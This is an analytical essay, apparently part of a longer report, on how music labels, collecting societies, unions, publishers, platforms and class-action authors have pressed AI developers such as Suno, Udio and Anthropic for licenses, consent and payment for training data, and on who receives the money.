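Brody named only the two companies still suing in the labels' case and gave independent musicians no similar assurance. If his list of data sources was complete, Suno also left out their recordings, and they benefited from a promise that Warner had negotiated. If the list was incomplete, their music could still be in the new models without a license.

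### What Universal and Sony are still fighting over

The labels' Boston complaint listed 560 recordings, which they called illustrative because Suno would not say what it had trained on. After gaining access to the training data through the case, they used Audible Magic, a service that recognizes recordings from their sound, to identify 61,026 more. In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused to let the labels add these to the case. He thought doing so would delay a decision on fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026), but he noted that the labels could file a separate suit. A month later they filed one covering 60,202 recordings.

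Suno responded by pleading fair use and copyright misuse by the labels, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause the new suit until he had ruled on fair use in the old one, and that he extended the old case's schedule the same day. The motions that could decide the old case are now due on June 22, 2027, more than five months later than the March schedule had set.

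In New York, Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. A judge there also refused to let it add more than 30,000 recordings to its case (Music Business Worldwide, *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, 2026). Sony filed another suit against Udio in July 2026 (Moon, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, 2026). The court's most recent order, dated December 1, gives Udio until December 18 to hand over a sample of users' prompts and the songs they produced. Sony and Udio hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, and had already obtained ten other extensions in the case (Bot Mutiny, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*, 2026). Sony can keep paying lawyers through delays that would exhaust most musicians.

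As of early December 2026, no American court had decided whether either company's training was fair use.

### Independent artists and the labels' legal work

Tony Justice, a country singer and truck driver, sued Suno and Udio in June 2025. He wants to represent independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has been on streaming services since the start of 2021. His complaints argued that the major labels' lawsuits had left these people out.

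The labels helped the independent musicians anyway. In September 2025, weeks after Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, the labels began trying to add claims to their lawsuits about how the two AI music companies had obtained their recordings. YouTube uses what the labels call a "rolling cipher" to hide the address of the file behind each video, but stream-ripping software can get around it and save the file. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and allows damages of up to $2,500 for each act.

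Suno and Udio replied that the Act bans circumventing controls on access but not controls on copying, and that anyone can already watch a YouTube video. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein declined to dismiss Sony's claim against Udio on that ground because he needed more facts about how YouTube's measures worked, according to MLex's *Udio will continue to face DMCA claim over YouTube scraping* (2026). In May he let Justice's version of the claim proceed too, writing that he saw "no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony," according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

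The same thing happened in Boston, where Saylor allowed the labels' claim against Suno on August 18, 2026, after almost a year of argument, and relied on that ruling two days later when he refused to dismiss Justice's claim. Olson's theory predicts that large groups will struggle to provide this kind of collective good for themselves. Justice's lawyers still had to oppose both motions, but Sony and Universal had paid to establish the point. The ruling may be especially useful to musicians who never registered their songs, because courts have generally not required registration for circumvention claims.

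But the artists had no label's victory to rely on for one of their arguments. Justice claims that songs generated by Suno infringe his copyrights, and the labels are not currently making that claim about their own recordings. Suno objected that Justice had not identified any generated song that resembled his. His complaint instead gave about 100 examples that resembled other people's songs. Saylor let the claim proceed because he thought it plausible that Suno had copied the plaintiffs' songs in the same way, and he left the proof for later, according to Music Business Worldwide. Hellerstein dismissed the equivalent claim against Udio because it lacked specific allegations, but gave Justice 30 days to add some, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026).

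These early rulings let claims continue but did not find that Suno or Udio had broken the law. No judge had certified the class in either case.

Relying on the labels is risky for the artists, who can't control whether the labels settle or win. If Universal and Sony settle with Suno before Judge Saylor rules on fair use, Justice's side will have to pay for the experts and argue the question alone. If the labels stay and lose on fair use, the central issue, Justice will face a judge who has already ruled against his position.

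Other independent musicians have sued without waiting for Justice's case. David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, leads a group that filed a proposed class action against Google in March 2026, making Google the fourth AI developer it had sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). In Galanter's terms, Woulard's group has begun to look like a repeat player. But in at least one case it is stuck on jurisdiction. Udio argued in April that an Illinois court has no authority over how it developed its technology, according to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. Some of this difficulty was avoidable, because the group chose to sue in Illinois, whose privacy law it relies on.

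Zachary Bishop, an electronic musician in Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio on December 4, 2026. Boles (2026), in *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping*, reports that Bishop typed "Song in the style of Zanther" and got a track with about 30 seconds that he says substantially reproduce one of his choruses. Justice lacks this kind of evidence. But at the statutory maximum, Bishop would receive $600,000 for four songs, compared with $84 million for the 560 recordings in the labels' first case against Suno.

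### GEMA and the songwriters it represents

Most songwriters are as scattered as these artists, but many belong to a collective management organization, which licenses many creators' rights together and shares out the money. Germany's is GEMA, which has more than 100,000 members. GEMA says in its statement *Court rules in favour of music creators* that it repeatedly asked Suno to take a license and got no response. It sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool."

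On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on most of its claims. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, a title and a musical style into Suno, without describing the melody. Some of the resulting songs closely matched the originals, though getting them took between 4 and 176 identical prompts. The judges inferred from this that the model had memorized the works. They held that a memorized song is a copy, and that Suno had therefore made copies in Germany, where it keeps versions of the model on servers.

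The judges also ruled, under American law, that Suno's training in the United States was not fair use. In their view, the rulings in favor of Anthropic and Meta did not help Suno because nobody in those cases had shown that the models reproduced the books they were trained on.

GEMA could bring the American part of the case in Munich only because it is a collecting society. The court relied on a German statute about such societies, which a label or a music publisher could not have used, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) points out. The law therefore gave GEMA a power that its members would not have had alone, over the same songs and the same copying. The case also took some preparation, as composers and publishers signed extra agreements with GEMA to cover AI uses, mostly while the dispute was under way, according to PPC Land's *Suno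 loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026).

GEMA's victory was limited. The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach, but it awarded damages in principle for only three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth, and has not set an amount. Suno can appeal, and said in August that it was considering an appeal. GEMA also chose famous songs. A member whose song appeared once in the training data might find it much harder to get the model to reproduce it, and would then have less evidence of copying in Germany.

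GEMA's experience suggests that organization alone does not always make developers respond. Suno knew that GEMA represented a very large group but, by GEMA's account, ignored it until GEMA sued. Denmark's Koda also sued Suno in November 2025, and Canada's SOCAN did so in September 2026. Britain's PRS for Music has since joined the Danish case, according to the site that published Boles's report.

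GEMA is also trying to make licensing easier. A week before the ruling, it began selling access to a dataset of about 178,000 licensed sound files for training music models, and it already has a customer.

### Offers to independent musicians

Independent musicians do receive offers from AI companies, but mostly through an intermediary that already handles their music.

Merlin, which negotiates digital licenses for independent labels and distributors, reached an agreement with Udio in January 2026. Udio can train on music from members that opt in and will pay for it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio strikes AI licensing deal with Merlin*. The deal came two months after Warner's settlement with Udio, and Merlin says it had been talking with Udio for some time. The members who decide whether to opt in are companies, and Complete Music Update (2026) raised the question of whether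 the labels would ask their artists and session musicians first.

A newer offer comes from Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks for videos. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with Symphonic, a distributor for independent artists and labels, to train on recordings whose owners volunteer them. Neither company has disclosed the price or how many artists have joined. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) looked at the terms of Symphonic's general AI licensing program, which may differ from Sonilo's:

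- The artist gets 80 percent of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum.
- Joining commits everything in the artist's Symphonic account, not just chosen songs.
- Artists cannot freely join and leave during their distribution contract.
- Licenses already granted can continue after the contract ends, and a developer cannot simply remove a song from a model that has trained on it.

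This is a fairly weak form of consent. An artist willing to license old instrumentals but not a new album must license both or neither. A label of any size could ask to change such a clause, while a musician with one account will probably have to accept it as written or decline. Still, the musician is asked before training, which neither Suno nor Udio did with its early models.

Suno also made musicians a direct offer in June 2026, when it announced Spark, a program of cash grants, mentorship and marketing. The terms require artists to promote Suno and never criticize it, according to Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026). Spark pays a few chosen musicians for publicity. It hardly counts as accommodation, because it doesn't pay musicians in general for the use of their recordings, which is what Justice is asking for.

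### How much of the difference is organization?

The table puts each group at the highest degree of accommodation it is known to have reached.

| Group | Developer | How it applied pressure | What it got | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Suno | Lawsuit | License deal, new models, download limits | Share in control |
| Universal | Udio | Lawsuit | Compensation, licenses, a closed platform | Payment |
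| BMG | Suno | None in public | License deal, settlement of past use | Payment |
| Believe and TuneCore artists | Suno | Refusal to distribute | Optional paid products | Consent, with payment for those who join |
| Merlin's members | Udio | Negotiation | Optional paid training license | Consent, with payment for those who join |
| Universal and Sony | Suno | Lawsuits, continuing | Exclusion from v6, according to Suno | Partial change, no agreement |
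| Sony | Udio | Lawsuits, continuing | No settlement | Nothing |
| GEMA | Suno | Lawsuit | Court order, open to appeal | Nothing voluntary |
| Justice's proposed class | Both | Lawsuits, continuing | No settlement | Nothing |

Every group that secured payment or consent had a body to negotiate for it. Several groups with such a body still got nothing, so having one seems necessary for a deal but not sufficient.

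The major labels' head start does not fully explain why they have reached settlements and Justice has not reported any. Universal settled with Udio 16 months after suing it, and Warner settled with Suno after 17. Justice's two cases were almost 18 months old in early December 2026, with no reported settlement in either. But Universal and Sony had been suing Suno for 29 months by then, so organized groups can face long waits too.

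A more serious rival explanation is that the labels have larger and better-documented catalogs. Audible Magic could match tens of thousands of their recordings to Suno's training data, while Justice has yet to identify one generated song that copies his. A developer that cared only about what it might lose in court would settle with Warner first, even if every independent musician in America belonged to one association.

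Mid-sized publishers should help distinguish between the two explanations, because they are organized and keep good records but own far less than a major label. Reservoir, whose catalog includes "Ring of Fire," sued Suno in October 2026 over 1,050 compositions and put its claims at just over $186 million. Round Hill Music sued in August for damages it says could reach $1 billion, and says it does not intend to settle. Neither publisher has a deal, but the suits are too recent for that to show much. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026) reports that Reservoir accuses Suno of planning to "settle on the cheap later" and cites the Warner, BMG and Believe agreements as evidence that Suno could have bought licenses from the start.

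TuneCore's artists are a better comparison because, like many of the people in Justice's proposed class, they release their own music. Some musicians must belong to both groups. The TuneCore artists' individual catalogs are no more valuable, and their legal claims are no stronger. Yet Suno offered them a choice and a way to earn money because a company that handled their music had refused to carry Suno's music. Copyright law and the worth of any one artist's songs don't easily explain this, but it fits the idea that an organization can create leverage its members lack.

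The terms of these deals also reflect the companies' leverage. BMG could have sued over a large catalog, and its deal covered Suno's past copying as well as future use. Believe and TuneCore controlled a route to Spotify and Apple Music that Suno's users wanted. In announcing their deal, Shulman promised new products but did not mention payment for songs Suno had already used.

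## Who is paid when an organization signs for others

An AI developer that wants permission to use a work needs a signature from the rights holder, who is often not the person who made the work. A session guitarist plays for a fee, and the record company owns the recording. A staff reporter in the United States writes articles that legally belong to the newspaper from the start. The record company and the newspaper are intermediaries, and a developer that has paid the intermediary usually owes nothing to anyone else. What the guitarist or reporter gets depends on their contract with the intermediary, which they may have signed decades before anyone trained a model on music or news.

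In *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (2025), the legal scholar Xiyin Tang argues that copyright has long moved rights from people to firms. Tang warns against assuming that a firm's gains reach the people whose work it owns, because the interests of the two can be directly opposed. For example, individual creators have sued and gone on strike over AI, while the film studios that employ many of them have praised it as an aid to creativity. An intermediary strong enough to make a developer pay may also be hard for its own contributors to oppose.

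### The musicians' union against Universal and Warner

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026 over their licenses to Udio and, in Warner's case, to Suno as well. The union represents the instrumentalists, arrangers and copyists who work on recordings, many of them hired by the session. Its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that the licenses cover thousands of recordings made under the union's contract, and that the labels paid these musicians nothing and refused to tell the union which recordings they had licensed.

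The union claims breach of contract. Its Sound Recording Labor Agreement with the labels has a "new use" clause, Article 21(a), which applies when a company uses a recording made since January 1954 for a purpose the agreement does not cover. The company must then pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union agreement that covers recording for that purpose. Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) compares this to calling the musicians back into the studio. If a label licenses an old recording to a film, for instance, the union's film rates apply. But no union agreement covers sessions recorded to train an AI model.

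The labels say this settles the case. Universal's lawyers argued that the clause itself sets no price, so the company owes nothing until an AI agreement sets one, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. Warner argued that Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed their contract in March 2023, and that pay for AI use belongs in the talks on the next contract. In a letter quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*, Warner accused the union of trying to put a "judicial thumb on the negotiation scales."

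At a hearing on July 21, the union's lawyer conceded that the contract contains no rate for AI use. Judge Edgardo Ramos still asked why the labels should not pay the people who made the music, since the labels were presumably profiting from it. The judge summarized Universal's position as being that the musicians might be entitled to something but the two sides had to negotiate how much, and Universal's lawyer agreed.

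The union has three replies, which Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* describes:

- The clause can reasonably be read in more than one way, so the judge should not dismiss the case before hearing evidence.
- The contract does have rates for sampling, which it defines to include encoding part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. Those rates could apply to some of what the AI companies do.
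- Article 21(a) separately requires a label to tell the union which recordings it has put to a new use, who is on them and who received them. On the labels' reading, the union says, a company could escape this duty by never giving notice.

On wording alone, the labels have the stronger argument about payment, because the clause defines the amount by reference to another agreement. But their reading protects musicians least when a technology is newest, which is odd for a clause about new uses. The demand for information looks stronger than the demand for payment, since a label can list recordings without knowing what they are worth. Warner denies owing even a list when no union agreement covers the use.

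The two sides have bargained over new uses before. Warner's counsel told the judge that the parties negotiated the contract's terms on video games and foreign licensing to resolve a dispute over whether any union agreement applied to those licenses. Counsel called that dispute "dissimilar," although the lack of an applicable agreement is also the labels' main defense now. For some uses, including video games, the musicians now get a percentage of the label's licensing revenue. So a union without a rate can eventually win one, but it needs the labels' agreement, as it did before, and it has less to bargain with this time. It can threaten to withhold future sessions but can't withdraw performances already recorded, such as a guitar part from 1975. It also doesn't know which recordings the labels licensed or for how much.

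Ramos has paused discovery, in which the labels might have to hand over that information, and has encouraged the parties to keep bargaining. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that he was still considering the motions to dismiss in mid-September. If he denies them, discovery could reveal the terms of the AI licenses. The contract expired on January 31, but its rates were extended to July 31, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* page. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) reports that the union opened a round of talks in March with a rally in Times Square, with the slogan "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" By August the two sides had exchanged proposals on AI pay.

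The union for singers on the same labels' recordings has already negotiated some AI terms. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) says that a label that makes a track with a purely synthetic voice must pay streaming royalties into a fund for performers, as though a person had sung it. If the label licenses the track for another medium, it must notify the union and negotiate payment in good faith. These terms show that a union can set a price for an AI use before the money arrives. However, they cover tracks that labels make themselves, so they would not decide who gets paid when a label licenses old recordings to Suno.

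### What labels ask their artists

Featured artists, whose names are on the records, usually earn royalties and have more bargaining power than session players. The major labels have promised to ask them about some AI uses. In October 2025 Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, wrote that the company would require an artist's consent before licensing a model that uses their voice or generates new songs incorporating their existing ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. The next month, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, made a similar promise about artists' names, images, likenesses and voices.

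Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy of “legislate, litigate and license”* (2025) suggests a legal reason for these promises. Record contracts mostly deal with copyright and don't generally give the label wide rights over an artist's image, so both the label and the AI company could be liable if the label licensed an artist's voice without asking. Training on a recording, by contrast, mainly involves copyright, which the label often owns. In June 2026 the majors were still not seeking artists' general consent for training, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026).

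That month, 31 organizations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026). They said that major labels and publishers were notifying artists and songwriters in writing that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. The organizations called for specific consent, with no penalty for refusing, and for disclosure of how revenue is split among the creator, the label and the AI company. Annabella Coldrick, head of the British managers' association, said that creators had supported the labels' demand for consent from AI companies and were "simply requesting the same courtesy," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*.

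The record industry's international body, IFPI, replied that its members had sued infringers and developed licenses to ensure that artists and songwriters were paid. It did not commit its members to ending default opt-ins. Labels may not need a new signature from artists with older contracts. According to AXS TV, Billboard reported in April that labels could feasibly use the blanket licensing language common in American record deals to opt artists' work into training.

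Most of the 31 signatories represent managers, who are intermediaries too. The letter says AI companies should deal directly with artists and songwriters about their personal rights, "where applicable, through their managers." Managers usually earn a percentage of an artist's income, so they have reason to want it to grow. A musician without a manager might get little from the arrangement.

Consent also doesn't settle how much artists will be paid. Kyncl told Warner's staff in September 2026 that its artists and songwriters would share the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, Axios reported, but the published part of the note gives no percentage. Houghton's statement that the labels keep all the proceeds of such deals is therefore too strong, at least as a description of what Warner says it will do. After Universal's deal with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition had asked whether settlement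 money would go to artists or be set against their unrecouped advances, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. An advance is money a label pays up front and recovers from the artist's later royalties. If an artist still has $100,000 to pay off and the label credits $5,000 from an AI deal against it, the balance falls to $95,000 and the artist receives no cash.

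### News licenses and the people who write the news

News publishers have signed some of the largest known licenses for text. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's products. The Journal also reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year under a 2025 agreement that also covers the Times's recipes and its sports site, The Athletic.

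American publishers can usually license articles to AI developers without asking the reporters who wrote them, because an employer owns what its staff write as part of their jobs. When The Atlantic and Vox Media announced licenses with OpenAI in May 2024, unions at both companies objected that management had not consulted them. The unions could bargain over how the deals affected their members' jobs, but they had no copyright to withhold.

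French journalists have a stronger position. A 2019 law gives news publishers a right to payment when online services reuse their articles, and entitles journalists to an appropriate share. Le Monde's unions negotiated a share of a quarter of this revenue, and the newspaper applied the same percentage to its 2024 deal with OpenAI.

Freelancers' rights depend on their contracts, and an earlier dispute suggests how those contracts may change. In the 1990s the writer Jonathan Tasini and other freelancers sued The New York Times and other publishers for putting their articles into electronic databases. The Supreme Court ruled for the freelancers in 2001 because they had sold print rights but not database rights. By then, many publishers had begun requiring freelancers to hand over electronic rights as a condition of being published, so the ruling helped people with old contracts much more than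 people who needed new work. The AI clauses now appearing in record contracts could similarly limit what musicians who need new contracts gain, even if musicians win every dispute over old ones.

Small and local publishers have mostly missed out on large licenses. A local newspaper is organized enough to sign a license, sue and withhold its articles. But its archive adds little to a model already trained on thousands of others, and negotiating a license may cost the developer more than the archive is worth. Suing is also difficult. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in 2024 for removing copyright information from their articles, but did not claim infringement. A judge dismissed the case because they had not shown a concrete injury.

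Some local newsrooms have received grants instead. In 2023, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. The next year, it joined Microsoft in funding AI projects at five metropolitan news organizations. This money supported journalism and experiments with AI, but it did not pay local publishers in general for their articles. A developer can also stop making grants without losing access to articles it has already copied.

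### Which book publishers asked first

News Corp also owns HarperCollins, which in November 2024 instead began asking some nonfiction authors whether it could license their older books to an AI company. Bloomberg identified the company as Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 a title for three years, split equally between author and publisher, and a book was included only if its author agreed. The children's author Daniel Kibblesmith published his offer and turned it down.

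News Corp's book business was therefore asking individual authors for permission in the same year that the parent company licensed its newspapers' articles to OpenAI. The obvious difference is ownership. Trade authors generally keep their copyright and grant the publisher specified rights, and the Authors Guild argues that AI training is not among them. Academic authors more often sign over the copyright or grant very broad rights, and their publishers have varied in what they asked:

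| Publisher | What it asked authors | What authors were to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis | Nothing before its 2024 Microsoft deal | Royalties under existing contracts |
| Wiley | Nothing, and no opt-out | Royalties under existing contracts |
| Johns Hopkins University Press | To object by a deadline in 2025 | Probably under $100 a title |
| Cambridge University Press | To opt in | Royalties if they joined |
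| HarperCollins | To opt in | $2,500 a title |

Publishers received much larger sums. Taylor & Francis's parent company, Informa, announced an initial payment of $10 million from Microsoft and expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024. Wiley disclosed $44 million from two deals. An academic whose book is one of many thousands in such a package could receive very little even at a generous royalty rate.

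Cambridge University Press asked authors to sign an addition to their contracts, even though it often already had broad rights in their books, so ownership does not fully explain which publishers asked their authors for permission. These scattered authors got a choice without a strike or a lawsuit. A university press depends on scholars to write, review and recommend its books, so Cambridge may have wanted to avoid offending them. It may also have thought asking was the right thing to do, or doubted that its old contracts covered AI training.

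### Licenses for users' posts

Reddit and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, do not employ the people who write most of their content. Users keep the copyright in their posts but grant the site broad rights to use them. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Before going public that year, Reddit told investors that its data licenses were worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Users got none of this money, though Reddit reserved some shares for active users and moderators to buy.

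In 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit forums, mainly to protest new fees for outside apps. Reddit defended the fees partly by pointing to AI firms' use of its data. It exempted some accessibility apps and moderation tools but kept the fees. It also weakened the protest considerably by warning moderators that it could replace them if their forums stayed closed. The moderators were unpaid volunteers with no contract to enforce, and they could lose positions they had held for years.

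When Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their best answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Its terms gave it an irrevocable license to the posts, so users could stop contributing but could not withdraw what they had already posted.

Stack Overflow's moderators had been more successful in 2023, when they went on strike over a policy that limited their ability to remove AI-generated answers. They stopped doing unpaid daily work that the company needed, such as dealing with spam, and appointed representatives to negotiate. After about two months, the company agreed to revise the policy and made commitments about keeping copies of the site's data publicly available. The moderators neither asked for nor received a share of any licensing revenue. But unlike the users deleting old answers, they had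 future work they could withhold and representatives who could settle for them.

### What intermediaries contribute

Intermediaries have a reasonable argument for keeping part of the money. Litigation is expensive and can fail. The New York Times said it spent $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024 alone, which no freelancer could have afforded. Some deals would also never happen if a developer had to find every session player.

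The labels' settlements may also help people outside their catalogs. The Music Business Worldwide opinion article *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere* argues that the deal undermines AI companies' claim that paying for training is unrealistic. That is plausible, though a precedent for paying labels only partly extends to musicians.

In Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*, Kyncl gives a different reason for signing quickly. He argues that if users cannot do what they want on Suno, they may move to an unlicensed model in a place the labels cannot reach, which would leave artists with nothing. He has an obvious interest in defending the deal, but an artist who holds out for perfect terms does run this risk, and a single artist would struggle to judge how large it is.

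An intermediary can also get terms that a contributor could not get alone. Reddit says its licensees must respect users' decisions to delete posts, and it sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking posts without such an agreement. An individual user has no practical way to make an AI company check whether an old comment is still online. Users therefore get some benefit from Reddit's terms, even though Reddit keeps the fees.

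None of this establishes what share the intermediary should keep. HarperCollins offered its authors half, Le Monde passes on a quarter to its journalists, and Symphonic, a distributor that licenses independent musicians' recordings, gives them 80 percent of what it collects. These businesses have different costs, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but people broadly receive a larger share when they own what is licensed. Symphonic's musicians own their recordings, while Le Monde's reporters do not own the newspaper.

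The cost of negotiating justifies licensing a catalog in bulk more than it justifies leaving contributors out of the decision. Labels may be unable to find every musician on a recording from 1962, but they can find the artists they already send letters to about default opt-ins, and they could use the same letters to ask for consent.

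## What authors gained from a class action against Anthropic

Book authors face the free-rider problem that Olson described, and their existing organizations can do little with their copyrights. The Authors Guild, a professional association for American writers, can advise its members but doesn't own their books. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying pirated books, and asked to represent everyone whose books it had taken in the same way. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ended in a $1.5 billion settlement over 482,460 books.

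### Who paid for the case

The lawsuit cost far more than any author could have recovered alone. A court could have awarded at most $150,000 for one book. In *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal trial judge in California, valued the lawyers' time at about $27 million, including work they still expected to do, and their expenses at $2.6 million. The lawyers' draft of that order, *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), lists 20 depositions, 17 motions over the exchange of evidence and two million pages of material.

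The lawyers' time and expenses come to about $67 for each of the 440,490 books that owners eventually claimed. Almost any author would have gained by paying that for a share of the settlement, but few would have sent $67 to strangers in 2024 for a case that might lose. In the class action they didn't have to, because the lawyers' fee came out of the whole fund, so authors who had done nothing contributed as much per book as everyone else. The judge awarded the lawyers 3.75 times the value of their time, partly because they had risked earning nothing, which raised the cost to about $237 a book. Authors therefore paid roughly $170 more per book to avoid organizing the case and bearing the risk themselves.

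Some authors objected to the fee. Martínez-Olguín replied, quoting an earlier decision, that class actions allow "the vindication of aggregated interests that would otherwise go unaddressed."

A class action still needs a few volunteers. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson gave depositions, traveled to San Francisco for hearings and took part in the settlement talks. Their lawyers asked for $50,000 each for them, and the judge allowed $15,000 each. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* estimates that $15,000 equals about five hours of the lawyers' pay, so money is a weak explanation for why the three volunteered. But only three people had to be willing, which fits Oliver and Marwell's view that collective action depends on an unusually motivated minority.

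### From a split ruling to a settlement

Anthropic bought and scanned some of its books and downloaded others from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative," according to Fortune (2025). He did not excuse the pirated copies, and he scheduled a trial over them for December. In July he certified a class of authors and publishers with rights in the pirated books, but only for the piracy claim. His ruling on training therefore applies to the three named authors, not the rest of the class, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

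The piracy claims suited a class action because much the same evidence applied to every book. The court could check whether Anthropic had downloaded a book and whether anyone had registered its copyright, without working out how much its author had lost.

Class certification greatly increased the amount at stake. On their own, the three authors could have won at most $150,000 for each of a handful of books. For the 482,460 books that the settlement later covered, statutory damages would have totaled about $362 million at the ordinary minimum and $72.4 billion at the maximum. Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to review the certification, and the two sides finished their written arguments there before settling in August.

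The court certified the class only weeks after the piracy ruling, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two decisions led Anthropic to settle. Given the sums involved, both probably mattered. Anthropic could have settled cheaply with three people who had a strong claim, and it might have preferred to fight a huge class with a weak one.

*Kadrey v. Meta* is the closest comparison. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta for training its models on books that it, like Anthropic, had downloaded from pirate collections. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim. He rejected the authors' arguments that Meta's model could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. He thought they might have won by showing that AI-generated books would flood the market and displace human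 authors' work, but they had offered almost no evidence of this.

Chhabria had not certified a class, and he noted that his decision affected only the thirteen plaintiffs. Other authors therefore lost nothing by it, but Meta also never faced damages for all the other books it had copied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organization, because the Meta authors also lacked a favorable ruling on piracy. Alsup treated the downloading as a separate act that needed its own justification, while Chhabria considered it mainly as a step toward training.

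Alsup gave the Anthropic settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and retired at the end of the year. Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, after considering 54 objections and comments. Many objectors thought the payment of about $3,000 a book was too small. It was four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages but only 2 percent of the maximum. She answered that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a verdict of many billions might not have survived an appeal. Both risks were real, though Anthropic had much more to lose at trial than any single author did.

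### What each book earned

The final payment depends on how much the judge deducted and how many books the owners claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns writers about scams and bad contracts, reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fee | −$101,561,111 |
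| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration and later costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named authors | −$45,000 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed books | About $3,127 a book |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them about $101.6 million instead, which added roughly $195 to the payment for each book.

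Anthropic is paying the settlement in installments, so authors are being paid in installments too. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had deposited $1.05 billion, which had earned nearly $25 million in interest. The lawyers set the first payment at $2,203.56 a book, about 70 percent of the total, and planned to send it by November 15, but the date slipped to the week of November 23. The money then went out, at least for books whose owners agreed on how to divide it. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Milan was among those who received it.

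Anthropic owes the last $450 million, plus interest, within 30 days of going public. It listed its shares on November 19, so the payment is due by about December 19. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that the payment will add about $930 per book.

Many authors will keep only half. Publishers belong to the class because an author who grants a publisher exclusive rights in return for royalties makes it the legal owner of those rights. If the contract is still in force, the default for trade and university press books is an equal split:

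- An author who shares the award with a publisher gets about $1,564.
- Two co-authors who share it with a publisher get about $782 each.
- A self-published author, or one whose rights have reverted, gets the full $3,127.

Textbooks have no default split, so their authors and publishers must divide the money according to their contracts. A court-appointed official, called a special master, settles disputes that the two sides cannot resolve themselves.

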